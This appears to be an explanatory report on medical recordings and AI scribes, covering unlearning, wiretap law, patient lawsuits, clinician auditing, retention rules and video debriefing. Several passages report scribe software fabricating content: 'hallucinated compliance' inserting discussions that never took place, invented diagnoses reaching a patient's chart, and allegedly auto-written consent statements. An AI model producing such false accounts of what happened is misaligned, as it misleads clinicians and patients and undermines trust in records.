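Other methods adjust a finished model slightly to make it forget, but it is difficult to tell whether the model has lost the information or only stopped producing it. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, tested methods designed to remove text from language models without damaging their other abilities. The models kept on average 21% of the knowledge they were supposed to have lost. After *quantization*, which stores the weights with fewer digits so that a model runs on cheaper hardware, the share rose to 83%, so most of the knowledge had still been there. Quantization is routine, so a developer could undo the forgetting without intending to.

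A model trained on a million visits would hardly differ without one patient's recording, and it may be unable to reproduce anything she said. Models do sometimes memorise passages that are unusual or appear many times in the data, so a rare story is more likely to be reproduced than a routine knee complaint. But a patient may also object for reasons unrelated to leaks, such as not wanting to help a company build a product. Unlearning cannot resolve that objection if the company has already sold the product.

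Regulators can order a company to delete a trained model, which is more than a hospital could negotiate. In 2021 the US Federal Trade Commission made Everalbum, a photo storage app company, delete facial recognition models it had built with users' photos, because it had misled users about how it used them. The European Data Protection Board said in December 2024 that authorities may order a company to erase an unlawfully trained model where lesser measures would not work. These are penalties for companies that broke the law, and they don't give individual patients a way to withdraw.

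A patient's withdrawal of consent works only if it comes before the vendor anonymises the recording. A hospital could ask its vendor to wait a fixed number of weeks before copying anything for model training, and tell patients the date by which they need to withdraw.

### Eavesdropping law

HIPAA governs what a hospital does with patient information, while wiretap laws determine whether someone may record the conversation. The federal Wiretap Act and most states allow a recording if one participant consents, and a doctor who starts the recording meets that requirement. About a dozen states, including California and Pennsylvania, generally require everyone's consent to record a private conversation.

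Under an exception that patients' lawyers now use, one participant's consent does not satisfy the federal rule if the recording is made to commit a separate crime or civil wrong. *The Call is Coming from Inside the AI as Wiretap Claims Multiply* (Bleicher and Landis, 2026) describes a suit against Granola, a meeting notetaker, in which the plaintiff argues that breaking California's privacy law is itself such a wrong. A patient could similarly argue that a vendor recorded her partly to use her words in breach of medical confidentiality. The hospital would answer that its purpose was to produce a medical note.

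In California, the answer can also depend on whether the vendor making the recording counts as an outsider to the conversation. Section 631 of the California Invasion of Privacy Act prohibits outsiders from intercepting communications in transit, but it does not cover participants in the conversation. Vendors argue that they should be exempt too. Under the *extension* test, a vendor that only records for its customer is treated like a tape recorder the customer owns, but becomes an outsider if it uses the conversation for its own purposes. Under the *capability* test, a vendor is an outsider if it could use the conversation for its own purposes, whether or not it does.

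A federal judge in San Francisco applied the capability test in *Ambriz v. Google* in February 2025. Callers to companies such as Verizon and Hulu objected that Google's software had transcribed their calls and suggested replies to customer service staff. Google's terms allowed it to train models on the calls only with its business customer's permission, but the judge let the case proceed because the callers had plausibly alleged that Google was capable of using the calls. In August 2025 another judge on the same court refused to dismiss claims against ConverseNow, whose voice assistant takes telephone orders for restaurants, according to Duane Morris' *California Court Allows Privacy Claims Against AI Voice Assistant*. Both were early rulings, and neither found that the company had broken the law.

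A vendor whose contract lets it de-identify conversations and keep the result would struggle to pass the capability test. Under the extension test, patients would need to allege that the vendor actually used the data. Bleicher and Landis report that a woman who telephoned a Chipotle restaurant is suing SoundHound, whose software answered the call. She relies on SoundHound's privacy policy, which said that the company uses conversations to improve its services. She had heard a notice that the call would be recorded, but argues that it did not tell her an AI company would receive the recording and use it for its own purposes. Dougherty would make the same argument about scope, but hers is a legal claim that a court can rule on.

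Section 632 of the same California act matters more in the consulting room. It prohibits recording a confidential conversation without the consent of everyone in it, and it applies to participants as well as outsiders, so a hospital that secretly records a patient cannot avoid the prohibition by showing that the vendor is merely a tool. Section 631 fits telephone and video appointments better, because the conversation travels over a network.

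Vendors and hospitals also have procedural defences. In July 2026 a federal court dismissed a complaint about Google's Gemini assistant in Gmail, Chat and Meet because the plaintiffs had not identified any personal information that Gemini had accessed. They have since amended the complaint. Patients with a scribe-drafted note in their records should find it easier to identify such information, since the note shows what the software captured.

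### Four lawsuits over Abridge

Since late 2025, patients have filed four lawsuits against American health systems over their use of Abridge. No court appears to have ruled on whether the hospitals in these cases broke the law, so most of what follows is allegation.

*Lawsuit claims Sharp HealthCare secretly recorded exam room conversations without patient consent* (de Marco, 2025) reports that Jose Saucedo sued Sharp in San Diego Superior Court. Saucedo says he learned of the recording when he read the notes of a July 2025 appointment. The notes stated that he had been told about the recording and had consented, which he denies. He alleges that the software inserted such statements automatically and that Abridge employees could review the audio. He says the clinic acknowledged the recording and apologised when he complained. If he proves that the software wrote the consent statements, Sharp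 will lose its most obvious evidence that other patients agreed.

Saucedo's lawyers estimate that Sharp may have recorded more than 100,000 patients. According to ArcaMax, the suit cites a state law that allows $5,000 per violation. One violation for each of 100,000 patients would come to $500 million, but Saucedo has not asked for a specific sum, and a court would first have to let him represent the other patients. Sharp said that patient safety and privacy are its top priorities and that it could not comment on pending litigation.

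Three patients sued Sutter Health and MemorialCare, two other Californian systems, in federal court on 8 April 2026. *Class Complaint and Demand for Jury Trial* (2026), filed by their law firm, Potter Handy, is mainly about recording conversations and sending them to an outside company without clear notice. The patients also believe that people or systems outside the hospital "may" have reviewed recordings for purposes that include "model improvement", but they do not allege that Abridge trained a model on their visits. The law firm Alston & Bird notes this focus on the recording itself. A hospital with a strict contract on data use could therefore still lose.

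The complaint relies on California's privacy and medical confidentiality laws and on the Wiretap Act, and does not allege a HIPAA violation. The HIPAA Journal's *Lawsuit Alleges AI Platform Illegally Recorded Patient-Clinician Conversations* explains that HIPAA does not require consent for this use if the hospital has a proper business associate agreement. A Sutter spokesperson said Sutter evaluates its technology carefully and uses it lawfully.

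The claim under California's Confidentiality of Medical Information Act has become harder to assess since the complaint. In May 2026 the California Supreme Court decided *J.M. v. Illuminate Education*, which did not involve scribes. Maatman, Riley and colleagues summarise the ruling as making injury under the act depend on whether a company exposed medical information to a substantial risk of unauthorised use. Sutter can argue that sending audio to a supplier under contract creates no such risk. Patients would have a better reply if they could show that the supplier used the audio for its own purposes.

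In Pennsylvania, a class action reported in November 2026 concerns Allegheny Health Network, a group of 14 hospitals, and its parent company, Highmark Health. *Wiretapping class action targets AI in the doctor's office* (O'Brien, 2026) reports the claim that health care providers who use AI recording technology violate the state's wiretapping law. When the network introduced Abridge, HIT Consultant described the recordings as made "with patient consent", so the argument will probably depend on what patients were told and how. In February 2026 a federal judge in the state dismissed a claim under the same law against another health system, Penn Highlands Healthcare, over analytics software on its website. The plaintiffs had not given specifics about how they used the site, according to Inside Class Actions' *Pennsylvania Court Dismisses WESCA Suit Alleging Use of Analytics Tools* (2026).

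The case against Dayton Children's Hospital in Ohio raises the issue of model training most directly. WHIO's *Dayton Children’s Hospital faces lawsuit over AI recording tool* (2026) reports that a mother, identified as Jane Doe, filed a complaint in federal court alleging that nobody told her family that Abridge was recording her children's visits. Van Alstin (2026), in *Children’s hospital sued for allegedly sharing patient conversations to train AI model*, adds that the visits included mental health care and that the mother accuses the hospital of letting Abridge use the conversations to improve its products. She alleges that families' most private disclosures became "raw materials" for AI. She wants the court to award damages and stop the hospital from using the tool.

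Ohio requires only one participant's consent to a recording, which may explain why the mother's lawyers stress what Abridge did afterwards. Under that rule, failing to ask at the start of the visit is a weaker claim, and the vendor's own purposes matter more. Dayton Children's "strongly" disputes the allegations and describes its technology as secure and HIPAA-compliant, but a vendor can comply with HIPAA and still train models on de-identified visits. Van Alstin writes that the court has already granted class-action status. WHIO reports only that the mother filed the suit, and its account is far more plausible within days of filing.

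The suits target Sharp, Sutter and Dayton Children's, although many of the allegations concern what Abridge does. In Abridge's business associate agreement, the hospital guarantees that it has obtained every consent the law requires before it puts data on Abridge's systems. If a court finds the consent inadequate, Abridge can cite that guarantee to argue that the hospital bears the risk.

### Royal Free and I-MED

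Regulators in Britain and Australia have decided two cases in which a health provider gave patients' data to an AI company without asking the patients. Neither case involved recorded conversations.

The Royal Free, a London hospital trust, gave DeepMind, Google's AI company, the identifiable records of about 1.6 million patients. DeepMind was building Streams, an app to alert doctors to acute kidney injury. The trust argued that patients had given implied consent because the app supported their care. In July 2017 the Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data protection regulator, found that the trust had broken data protection law and had not adequately told patients that it would use their records to test the app. The National Data Guardian, who advises the NHS on confidentiality, had separately concluded that implied consent was the wrong basis because the trust had transferred the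 records for testing, not direct care.

Streams did not use a trained AI model, so the case is not a ruling on model training. It matters for scribes because developing a tool to help patients is a separate purpose from treating them, even if the same hospital does both. A vendor that tests a new scribe feature on last month's consultations is in much the same position as DeepMind was. The regulator required the trust to sign undertakings and commission an audit but did not fine it. A former patient later sued Google and DeepMind on behalf of all 1.6 million people. The High Court struck out his claim, and the Court of Appeal upheld that decision in December 2024, because he had to show that every member of the group had a viable claim and patients' circumstances differed too much.

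The Australian decision favoured the companies. I-MED, the country's largest radiology provider, gave scans and their reports to Annalise.ai, its joint venture with the AI company Harrison.ai, to train software that helps to read medical images. The data covered just under 30 million imaging sessions between 2020 and 2022. After the news site Crikey reported in 2024 that patients had not been asked, the Office of the Australian Information Commissioner made preliminary inquiries. It ended them in 2025 without further action because it was satisfied that I-MED had de-identified the data well enough that it no longer counted as personal information, so the Privacy Act did not require consent.

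I-MED had searched the files for identifying text, replaced patient numbers with codes and shifted dates. Its contract prohibited Annalise.ai from trying to re-identify anyone. A few files still contained personal details, which the companies then dealt with. The regulator said that closing its inquiries did not mean it endorsed I-MED's practices.

A scribe vendor could cite the I-MED decision, but would find its recordings harder to defend as de-identified. A chest X-ray contains no voice and no account of the patient's week, and the radiologist's report is short and written in standard terms. A recorded consultation would need much heavier editing to reach the same standard, and a regulator would have reason to test whether current language models could re-identify patients from the edited version.

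## Can the same recording measure quality and judge staff?

A recording made for the medical note can help a hospital measure quality across hundreds of visits, but it is a poor basis for judging one doctor. HIPAA lets an American hospital use it for both without the patient's authorization, because both count as health care operations. But clinicians may talk differently if they know their conversations will be scored. A recording used for both the medical note and quality review can also lack the legal protection of one made only for quality review.

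### Comparing transcripts with guidelines

Auditors usually work from notes, billing codes and outcomes. Misrai and colleagues want them to use transcripts as well, and cite an estimate that about 20% of care is unnecessary or of low value. A transcript could help an auditor see whether a surgeon gave the patient good reasons for an operation.

AI-drafted notes can also contain errors that make a clinic's care look better than it was. *The Ethics of AI Scribes as Epistemic Agents* describes "hallucinated compliance", in which software inserts standard sections about things that nobody discussed or did. A hospital that audits only its notes would count an invented discussion of surgical risks as a real one.

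In the audit that Misrai and colleagues propose, reviewers first write down their criteria, using the version of the guideline in force on the day of each visit. They draw a random sample of visits across different levels of clinical risk, and add any visits involving a serious event on a list agreed beforehand. They read each transcript alongside the patient's test results and earlier consultations. If reviewers disagree, another independent reviewer reviews the case. The clinician can contest a finding before it goes on file.

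A transcript contains only what people said. A surgeon may rule out a treatment after looking at a scan and never mention it, so Misrai and colleagues want reviewers to be able to answer "insufficient information". They also don't count a justified departure from a guideline as an error. Speech recognition makes more mistakes with some accents and languages, so a doctor with many immigrant patients could appear to have skipped questions that the software transcribed incorrectly. Misrai and colleagues want vendors to publish their error rates for each language and population.

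There is good evidence that auditing clinicians' work and giving them the results improves care. There is much less evidence for doing this with transcripts, and Misrai and colleagues cite only their own pilot study.

### Duke's automated scoring system

Trained coders need 60 to 90 minutes to label a half-hour recording, so a hospital can't score thousands of visits by hand. *An Agentic AI System for Multi-Framework Communication Coding* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes MOSAIC, a system at Duke University that labels a transcript in five to eight minutes for about $1.25. It identifies features such as open questions, empathic replies and remarks that suggest bias.

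The team collected 174 recordings from rheumatology, obstetrics and gynaecology. Duke's own scribe software transcribed them, and clinicians checked the transcripts. Coders labelled the conversations using five codebooks covering clinicians' empathy, the overall quality of the relationship, attempts to change a patient's habits, the patient's own behaviour, and bias. The researchers developed MOSAIC on 54 transcripts and tested it on the other 120.

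MOSAIC processes a transcript in pieces of up to 400 words. For each piece, it retrieves the ten most relevant codebook rules and up to ten examples of past mistakes, including missed labels and wrongly applied ones. Two copies of OpenAI's GPT-4o label the piece independently. GPT-5.2 then resolves differences between their labels and flags doubtful cases for a person to check.

On the test transcripts, MOSAIC reached a weighted F1 score of 95.6%, compared with 89.5% for a single model using the same codebooks. An F1 score falls when software misses a behaviour or reports one that isn't there. The weighting makes common labels count for more, and the most common label by far was "None". The human coders found something to label in 854 turns of conversation and nothing in 40,271. Software that labelled every turn "None" would agree with them about 98% of the time, so a high overall score is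 weak evidence that MOSAIC can find empathy or bias. Yang and colleagues accept that this imbalance may distort their results.

MOSAIC added about ten labels per visit that the coders had not assigned (1,253 in total) and missed about six that they had (768 in total). The coders had labelled only about seven turns per visit. Some of the added labels may be right, because MOSAIC found empathic remarks that the coders had overlooked. But a hospital would be unwise to compare two doctors by these labels, let alone use them in an appraisal.

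Averages over many visits are more useful, provided the errors affect all groups of patients and doctors similarly. The Duke team could not test this because it had no data on race or ethnicity. Transcripts also leave out tone of voice, which probably explains why MOSAIC did worst on the overall quality of the relationship. A coder who hears the recording can tell a concerned doctor from one who is merely attentive, even if both use the same words.

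Patients and clinicians both gave written or electronic consent to Duke's research. A hospital that ran MOSAIC on its archive of scribe transcripts would normally have no such consent from either group.

### Cameras in the operating room

Operating-room platforms record much more than conversation. The best known, the OR Black Box, combines video and sound from the room with the patient's vital signs so that reviewers can reconstruct what happened. The surgeon Teodor Grantcharov developed it in Toronto and modeled it on aircraft flight recorders.

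Other software measures the surgeon's technique. *Enhancing Surgical Performance in Cardiothoracic Surgery with Innovations from Computer Vision* (Constable, Shum and Clark, 2024) reviews programs that track a surgeon's hands in ordinary video and calculate how long the hands are idle, how far they travel and how many movements a task takes. Experts generally pause less and use fewer movements.

A *classifier* assigns a surgeon a skill level by comparing a new video with videos of surgeons whose level is known. Classifiers in published studies are typically more than 80% accurate, so they might misclassify up to one video in five. They may also give lower ratings to surgeons whose technique is unusual but equally safe, because they learn any difference between experts and novices in the data, even one that doesn't affect patients.

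A surgeon's score can also depend on other people. Constable and colleagues cite evidence that teams whose members know each other well miscommunicate less, so the same surgeon might score worse with assistants they don't know well. Constable and colleagues recommend that surgeons use classifiers mainly as feedback to improve their own technique.

### Do people behave differently when someone is measuring?

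Hand hygiene is the standard example of measurement that changes what it measures. For *Quantification of the Hawthorne effect in hand hygiene compliance monitoring* (2014), researchers logged every use of soap and hand-rub dispensers on two hospital units for eight months and tracked where the hospital's hygiene auditors went. Staff used each dispenser within sight of an auditor 3.75 times an hour, compared with 1.48 times for dispensers out of sight at the same moment. In the few minutes before an auditor arrived, the rate was 1.50, so the increase came after staff could see the auditor and was not explained by auditors arriving at busy times.

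De Masi and colleagues cite these figures, though they credit them to a different study, to argue that recording may capture a performance instead of normal practice. But the rise occurred in the hallways, and nothing changed significantly inside patients' rooms.

Unlike a visiting auditor, an AI scribe is present at every appointment, so staff may get used to it. Vaisman, Bannerman and Matelski (2020), in *Out of sight, out of mind*, found that an auditor's effect on hand hygiene lasted only a limited time. In *Comparing human to electronic observers to monitor hand hygiene compliance*, sensors in a São Paulo intensive care unit ran day and night. With no human observer present, staff cleaned their hands on 40.3% of the occasions when they should have. Human observers had recorded rates of 56.3% and 64.7% in earlier phases. Staff apparently reacted much more to the person than to the device.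 De Masi and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which people reported changing their behaviour less for a video camera than for a human observer.

None of these studies measured how doctors talk when they expect someone to audit the transcript. Recording may have little effect on doctors if nothing comes of it, but they have a reason to keep it in mind if it feeds into an appraisal. Misrai and colleagues, who support auditing, worry about "defensive, performative verbalization". A surgeon could satisfy a requirement to discuss alternatives with one rushed sentence at the end of the visit, and the audit score would improve without the patient understanding any more. Reviewers can also become careless, for example by trusting a software flag without reading the conversation around it.

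De Masi and colleagues point out a further problem for AI development. If clinicians avoid unusual but appropriate decisions because they are on camera, a model trained on the footage will learn the more cautious decisions they make instead.

### Keep the transcript or delete it?

Hospitals cannot audit transcripts they no longer have. Goodman and Morgan reported that most US institutions delete transcripts, and they want hospitals to keep more of them. According to IPCSG's summary, committees led by hospital lawyers usually decide whether to keep transcripts, and Goodman and Morgan think these committees see the risks of keeping them but not the benefits. Many hospitals never receive the audio.

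One benefit of reusing recordings is finding out how often scribes make mistakes. Goodman and Morgan say we lack peer-reviewed studies of how often notes from real visits contain errors and whether clinicians catch them. They cite a scribe that made up diagnoses of diabetes and suspected heart disease, which reached the patient's chart and influenced their care. Researchers could also use transcripts to learn whether doctors who interrupt more often make more diagnostic errors, or whether people with rare cancers mention subtle symptoms years before diagnosis. Vendors that keep de-identified transcripts can study conversations that hospitals have deleted.

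Recordings carry legal risk. Malpractice insurer ProAssurance's *Always On* warns doctors that most malpractice cases now include a request for the digital messages and metadata in the medical record. Huang and colleagues expect that lawyers or complaint investigators could ask for transcripts too. Jim Flynn, a lawyer quoted in Epstein Becker Green's *Jim Flynn and Alaap Shah Quoted in Healthcare IT News*, cautions that keeping too much creates its own legal risk.

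But this argument for deletion mainly serves the hospital. If a transcript would help an injured patient prove what a doctor said, deleting it protects the hospital at the patient's expense. Privacy and security are better arguments for deletion.

Goodman and Morgan suggest permanently de-identifying transcripts so that nobody can link them to a patient or clinician. This would stop managers from using them against individual doctors, but reviewers who found a missed diagnosis could not call the patient back. Removing names from a half-hour conversation also does not reliably hide a person's identity.

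Goodman and Morgan also propose legal protection for transcripts that remain linked to patients, perhaps a "blackout" period during which malpractice lawyers could not demand them. Hospitals might then keep more transcripts, but injured patients without their own recordings would lack this evidence until the period ended. Goodman and Morgan expect more patients to make their own recordings, and warn that a hospital that has deleted its transcript will have nothing to compare with the patient's version.

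To measure quality, a hospital could keep, say, 200 randomly chosen transcripts a month and delete the rest once the doctor has signed the note. That sample would be enough to estimate how often the scribe makes mistakes, and far fewer transcripts could be stolen.

### Why the recording's purpose matters in American law

In the United States, whether a patient or her lawyer can obtain a recording depends largely on why the hospital made it and how staff have used it since, because both can affect its legal category.

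| Category | What belongs in it | Who can obtain it | What weakens the hospital's claim to withhold it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical record | The signed note and other records of the patient's care | The patient, and courts | The hospital generally has no such claim |
| Administrative aid | Material that helps staff produce the record, such as scribe audio in the Washington case | Not the patient under Washington's records law; a court may still order its release in a lawsuit | Use in the patient's care, or for a purpose the law does not list |
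| Protected quality review | Material that a hospital creates for a review committee or a patient safety organization | Usually nobody outside the review | The material already existed for another reason, or another law requires it |

The Washington case, *Raphael v. Mantei*, concerned the administrative category. Gail Renee Raphael wanted the recording of a telehealth visit in the spring of 2026, in which she and her primary care doctor at The Vancouver Clinic discussed the doctor's failed attempts to find her a rheumatologist.

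Washington law entitles patients to copies of their health information, but a provider may refuse to release information that it compiled and holds "solely for litigation, quality assurance, peer review or administrative purposes". In August the trial judge defined an administrative purpose as one "for the internal operation or use of an institution", and decided that helping doctors write notes qualifies. The American Medical Association, whose news site published Henry's account, had joined two Washington associations in a brief supporting the clinic. They compared the recording to dictation or handwritten jottings, which doctors discard once they have written the record, and argued that it contained no professional judgement.

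The analogy works for a recording that nobody uses after the doctor signs the note. It works less well if the doctor rereads the transcript before the patient's next appointment, because the transcript then helps guide care. It also fits badly with auditing, which is useful because transcripts contain evidence of the clinician's reasoning. A hospital can't easily tell a judge that transcripts contain no professional judgement while its quality committee uses them to assess that judgement.

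The ruling did not decide what a court can order a clinic to hand over in a malpractice case, where different rules apply. Law360's *When AI Listens, Are Patients Entitled To The Recording?* describes the dispute as a possible sign of future lawsuits.

Federal law protects quality review more strongly, but on narrower terms. The Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005 encourages hospitals to report errors to *patient safety organizations*, outside bodies that collect and analyse the reports. Material that a hospital prepares for one of these organizations and then reports to it becomes *patient safety work product*, which courts generally cannot order the hospital to release.

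The Act does not protect the medical record or any other original patient or provider record. It also does not protect information that exists separately from the hospital's system for gathering safety reports, even if the hospital sends a copy to a patient safety organization. A scribe recording is made to write the clinical note, so a hospital cannot protect it by filing a copy under quality review. Many states also protect the discussions of peer-review committees, but generally not records that already existed when the committee met.

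Courts have disagreed about material that serves more than one purpose. In *Charles v. Southern Baptist Hospital of Florida* (2017), a family suing over a patient's severe neurological injury asked for the hospital's adverse incident reports. The hospital had put them in its safety reporting system and argued that the federal Act protected them. The Florida Supreme Court ruled against the hospital because state law required it to create and keep such reports.

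In 2024 a federal appeals court took a more generous view in a case involving BayCare Medical Group, also in Florida. The trial judge had ordered the group to release quality documents because reporting was not their only purpose. The appeals court held that the Act does not require reporting to be the only purpose. This helps a hospital that writes an analysis for a patient safety organization and also uses it internally. The ruling probably doesn't help with a scribe transcript, because the clinic made the transcript for the note.

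### One transcript used for the note and for an audit

Suppose a man sees a urologist at a clinic in Washington State about an enlarged prostate. An AI scribe records the visit and the urologist signs the note the same day. The clinic normally deletes the transcript after 30 days.

On day 20 the clinic's quality committee randomly selects the visit for review and copies the transcript into its own folder. A reviewer fills in a scoring sheet and notes that the urologist recommended surgery without mentioning medication. Six months later the man has a complication from the operation, and his lawyer asks the clinic for all its records about him.

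The patient can have the signed note, which is part of his medical record. The clinic might refuse a request for the transcript under the state records law, whose exceptions include quality assurance and administrative purposes. If he sues, however, his lawyer can ask the court to order its release. Keeping the transcript in the committee's folder probably doesn't protect it, because the clinic made it to write the note. The scoring sheet is easier to protect because the reviewer created it for the audit, so the lawyer might get the transcript but not the reviewer's assessment.

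Without the audit, the clinic would have deleted the transcript five months earlier. Because the committee kept it for review, the patient had evidence that he would otherwise not have had. The clinic could limit its legal risk by deleting the transcript as soon as the reviewer finishes, unless it has reason to expect a lawsuit, in which case it must preserve relevant evidence.

Now suppose the reviewer reads the transcript before the operation, and the committee calls the patient to offer him another appointment to discuss medication. The call may spare him surgery, but staff have now used the transcript to make a decision about his care. That makes it harder for the clinic to argue that it holds the transcript "solely" for administration and quality assurance.

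HIPAA creates a similar difficulty. It gives patients access to their *designated record set*, which includes records that a provider uses to make decisions about them. Thompson Coburn's *Compliance Considerations and Practical Guidance for Deploying AI Scribes in Healthcare* advises organisations to state in their policies whether this set includes audio and draft transcripts. A policy is unlikely to settle the question if staff use the transcript for the patient's care. Flynn asks whether an AI output "materially informed or documented clinical decision-making", and in this case the transcript did. The clinic should still call the patient, but the law gives it an incentive not to.

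Operating-room cameras can avoid part of this problem because a hospital can install them for quality review alone, and the operation report doesn't depend on the footage. But the footage may still lose its protection. If the surgeon saves a clip to the patient's chart, it becomes part of the medical record. If reviewers use the footage to plan a second operation, that raises the same question as the urology clinic's telephone call.

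### What clinicians should be able to expect

Clinicians generally accept scribes because they save typing. An employer that later scores the transcripts changes the arrangement for both clinicians and patients. De Masi and colleagues cite a survey in which about half of physicians opposed recording clinical encounters and gave fear of litigation as a reason. Asking clinicians for consent helps, but they may not feel free to refuse when they depend on the hospital for their salary.

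According to Misrai and colleagues, the EU AI Act classifies systems that employers use to monitor and evaluate workers' performance and behavior as high-risk. A hospital's tool for auditing clinicians would probably qualify, and would then have to meet requirements on risk management, data governance, transparency, human oversight and monitoring after deployment. Because the classification depends on a tool's purpose, drafting notes would not put an AI scribe in this category, but scoring doctors from the same transcripts probably would. The EU has postponed these duties for workplace systems until December 2027.

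A stricter rule in the Act already prohibits employers from using AI to infer workers' emotions from their voices or faces, except for medical or safety reasons. Yang and colleagues want to add tone and rhythm of speech to MOSAIC so that it can assess relationships better. A European hospital that used such a version to measure how warm its doctors sound might break the law.

Misrai and colleagues also propose a "firewall" between audits meant for learning and decisions about discipline or performance. A quality committee or peer-review panel independent of the clinician's managers would run the audits. Small hospitals that cannot manage full independence should at least separate the roles, declare conflicts of interest and allow appeals. If audit information is used in disciplinary or performance decisions, the hospital should follow due process and should have warned of this possibility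 in its consent materials.

De Masi and colleagues would let the treating team control and review its own footage, at least in children's emergency care. The hospital would need separate consent to use it for performance metrics. They cite research in which the same video technology served either as surveillance or as a way for staff to reflect on their work, depending on who controlled it. Clinicians are probably more honest about mistakes when they control the recording, but an independent panel is more likely to find problems that a team would prefer not to discuss or has stopped noticing.

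The firewall would also limit how clinicians can use transcripts in their own defence. Misrai and colleagues suggest that a transcript showing sound reasoning could help a doctor in a lawsuit or professional review. But if a hospital discloses the transcripts that favour its doctors, it will find it hard to argue that the others are confidential.

No hospital can promise that audit findings will never lead to discipline, because a reviewer who hears a doctor humiliate a patient or sound drunk at work has to report it. Before the first audit, the hospital should list in writing the findings that reviewers would report for possible discipline, and show the list to everyone whose voice may be on the recordings, including nurses, trainees and interpreters.

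## Who may watch a recording for debriefing and teaching, including after emergencies?

The team that treated a patient needs much weaker permission than anyone else to watch the recording, because its members already saw what the recording shows. Students, trainees and colleagues from other teams learn new things about the patient, so the hospital should normally ask permission before showing it to them. After an emergency, there may be nobody to ask until days later.

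*Improving Newborn Resuscitation by Making Every Birth a Learning Event* describes a debriefing as a discussion led by a facilitator, not a lecture. The discussion is non-punitive and rests on the assumption that everyone was doing their best.

Hospitals often mix debriefing with teaching. According to *Impact of the Neonatal Resuscitation Video Review program for neonatal staff*, clinicians in video review programmes sometimes watch their own resuscitations and sometimes watch cases in which they may have had no part. Everyone on the staff of the newborn intensive care unit in Leiden may attend its weekly 15-minute video audit, according to den Boer's doctoral thesis, *Improving neonatal resuscitation* (2021). A unit at the University of Pennsylvania holds hour-long conferences six times a year and also has a live stream of resuscitations that staff elsewhere on the ward can watch. A nurse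 who was off duty when the baby was born attends such a meeting as a learner, even if the hospital calls it an audit.

| Who watches | What changes for the patient | What the hospital should do |
|---|---|---|
| The team that gave the care | Very little, since they were present | Tell patients that teams review recordings, and leave out those who object |
| Other staff of the same unit | People who may treat her next week see her at her worst | Ask her, or show a clip that does not identify her |
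| Trainees and teachers from elsewhere | Strangers see her, and copies may travel | Get explicit consent that names the audience, the distribution and an end date |
| The patient or her family | They can see for themselves what staff described | Warn staff beforehand, and have a clinician there to explain |

### Does watching the video improve care?

The best-known evidence comes from two Norwegian university hospitals. In *Video Performance-Debriefings and Ventilation-Refreshers Improve Quality of Neonatal Resuscitation*, Skåre, Boldingh and colleagues (2018) used cameras with motion sensors to film newborns who needed help with breathing. They recorded 440 such newborns in a year with 12,931 births.

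After about eleven weeks of filming at each hospital, the researchers introduced two kinds of training. Staff practised on a manikin in sessions of less than ten minutes, and teams met for about 45 minutes to watch and discuss a recording of one of their own resuscitations. The researchers compared 102 resuscitations from before the training with 160 from after. The median time until a baby breathed effectively without help fell from 196 to 144 seconds. The score for following the guidelines rose from 77% to 89%, though only one hospital had enough staff to score this. Babies' hearts did not recover significantly faster, and about as many babies went to intensive care as before.

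The study had no comparison group, so other changes during the year may have contributed to the improvement. The person who scored the videos also knew which phase they came from. Because the study included manikin practice, it can't show how much of the improvement came from the debriefings. ILCOR's *Effect of briefing and debriefing following neonatal resuscitation*, a review for the international committee that assesses evidence on resuscitation, excludes studies with this problem.

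The review does include an earlier report on the project's first phase. *Implementation and effectiveness of a video based debriefing programme* compared 74 resuscitations from before the debriefings began with 45 from afterwards, and the guideline score rose from 77% to 89%. The hospital later recorded the same gain with both kinds of training, so the debriefings may account for most of it. The share of babies whose heart rate was above 100 after two minutes rose from 71% to 82%, a difference small enough to be chance. On this evidence, video debriefing probably makes teams follow the guidelines more closely, but whether babies do better as a result is much less certain.

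Two randomised trials tested video debriefing after simulated resuscitations. Gamboa, Agudelo and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluation of two strategies for debriefing simulation in the development of skills*, assigned 24 clinicians in Colombia to a spoken debriefing with or without video, and both groups improved. In a larger trial in Uganda, reported in *Adding video-debriefing to Helping-Babies-Breathe training enhanced retention of neonatal resuscitation knowledge*, Odongkara, Tylleskär and colleagues (2020) found that health workers kept their skills better when their course included video debriefing. Neither trial measured what a hospital gains by filming real patients.

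The case for real footage is that staff remember and document emergencies badly. The Leiden unit compared its videos with its medical records and found that the records were often incomplete or wrong. Regular video audits there improved both the records and compliance with the guideline, according to *Improving Guideline Compliance and Documentation Through Auditing Neonatal Resuscitation*.

Staff who take part tend to like it. Den Boer interviewed 48 staff members in Leiden and Philadelphia, and all would recommend the practice to other units, provided that nobody uses it to punish people. Many had felt uncomfortable at first. Den Boer had joined the Leiden team and coordinated its audits, and she acknowledges that her colleagues may have been reluctant to criticise the audits in front of her.

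### Consent for teaching

In its ethics opinion on recording for education, the American Medical Association (AMA) tells doctors to explain to patients the recording's purpose, intended audience, expected distribution and possible harms. Only people involved in health care education may see the recording unless the patient specifically permits others. Patients may withdraw consent at any time, and doctors must tell them in advance what would then happen to the recording.

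The AMA does not tell doctors to delete a recording when a patient withdraws consent. A hospital could therefore comply by telling patients that it will stop showing the recording but keep the file. Many patients would probably assume that withdrawing consent means deletion, so the hospital should state on the consent form whether it will delete the recording.

British rules for trainee family doctors, who film consultations for a supervisor to review, are more precise. Scotland Deanery's *Guidance on Recording Patient Consultations in Primary Care* (2019) requires the patient to sign twice. A receptionist explains the recording and obtains the first signature before the patient sees the doctor. The patient returns to the desk afterwards to sign again, and without that second signature the practice deletes the recording the same day. This addresses two weaknesses of asking for consent to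 a scribe, because the patient doesn't have to refuse the doctor face to face and makes her final decision knowing what she has said.

The Scotland Deanery also limits what happens to copies:

- The practice erases the recording after the teaching event or after three months, whichever comes first, unless the patient agrees in writing to a longer period or there is a justifiable exception.
- A trainee may take a copy to a teaching session elsewhere only on an encrypted device, and deletes it when the session ends.
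- If the patient withdraws, in speech or in writing, it is good practice to confirm to her that the practice has deleted the recording.
- If she asks for a copy, the practice must provide it or prove that the recording no longer exists.

A log of recordings and the dates staff erased them serves as proof of deletion. The template log has no column for the device, so a practice that makes a second copy should log it separately. Otherwise a trainee could record the original as deleted while the copy is still on a device in a bag.

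The Royal College of General Practitioners' *Guidance for GP registrars and GP Educators on recording consultations* also calls for documented consent for each recording and for asking the patient again after the consultation. A recording made only for training cannot be used for anything else. Trainees do not have to record consultations, because a supervisor can observe them directly. A patient's refusal therefore has very little effect on the trainee, which makes it easier for the practice to accept.

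### Surgical video

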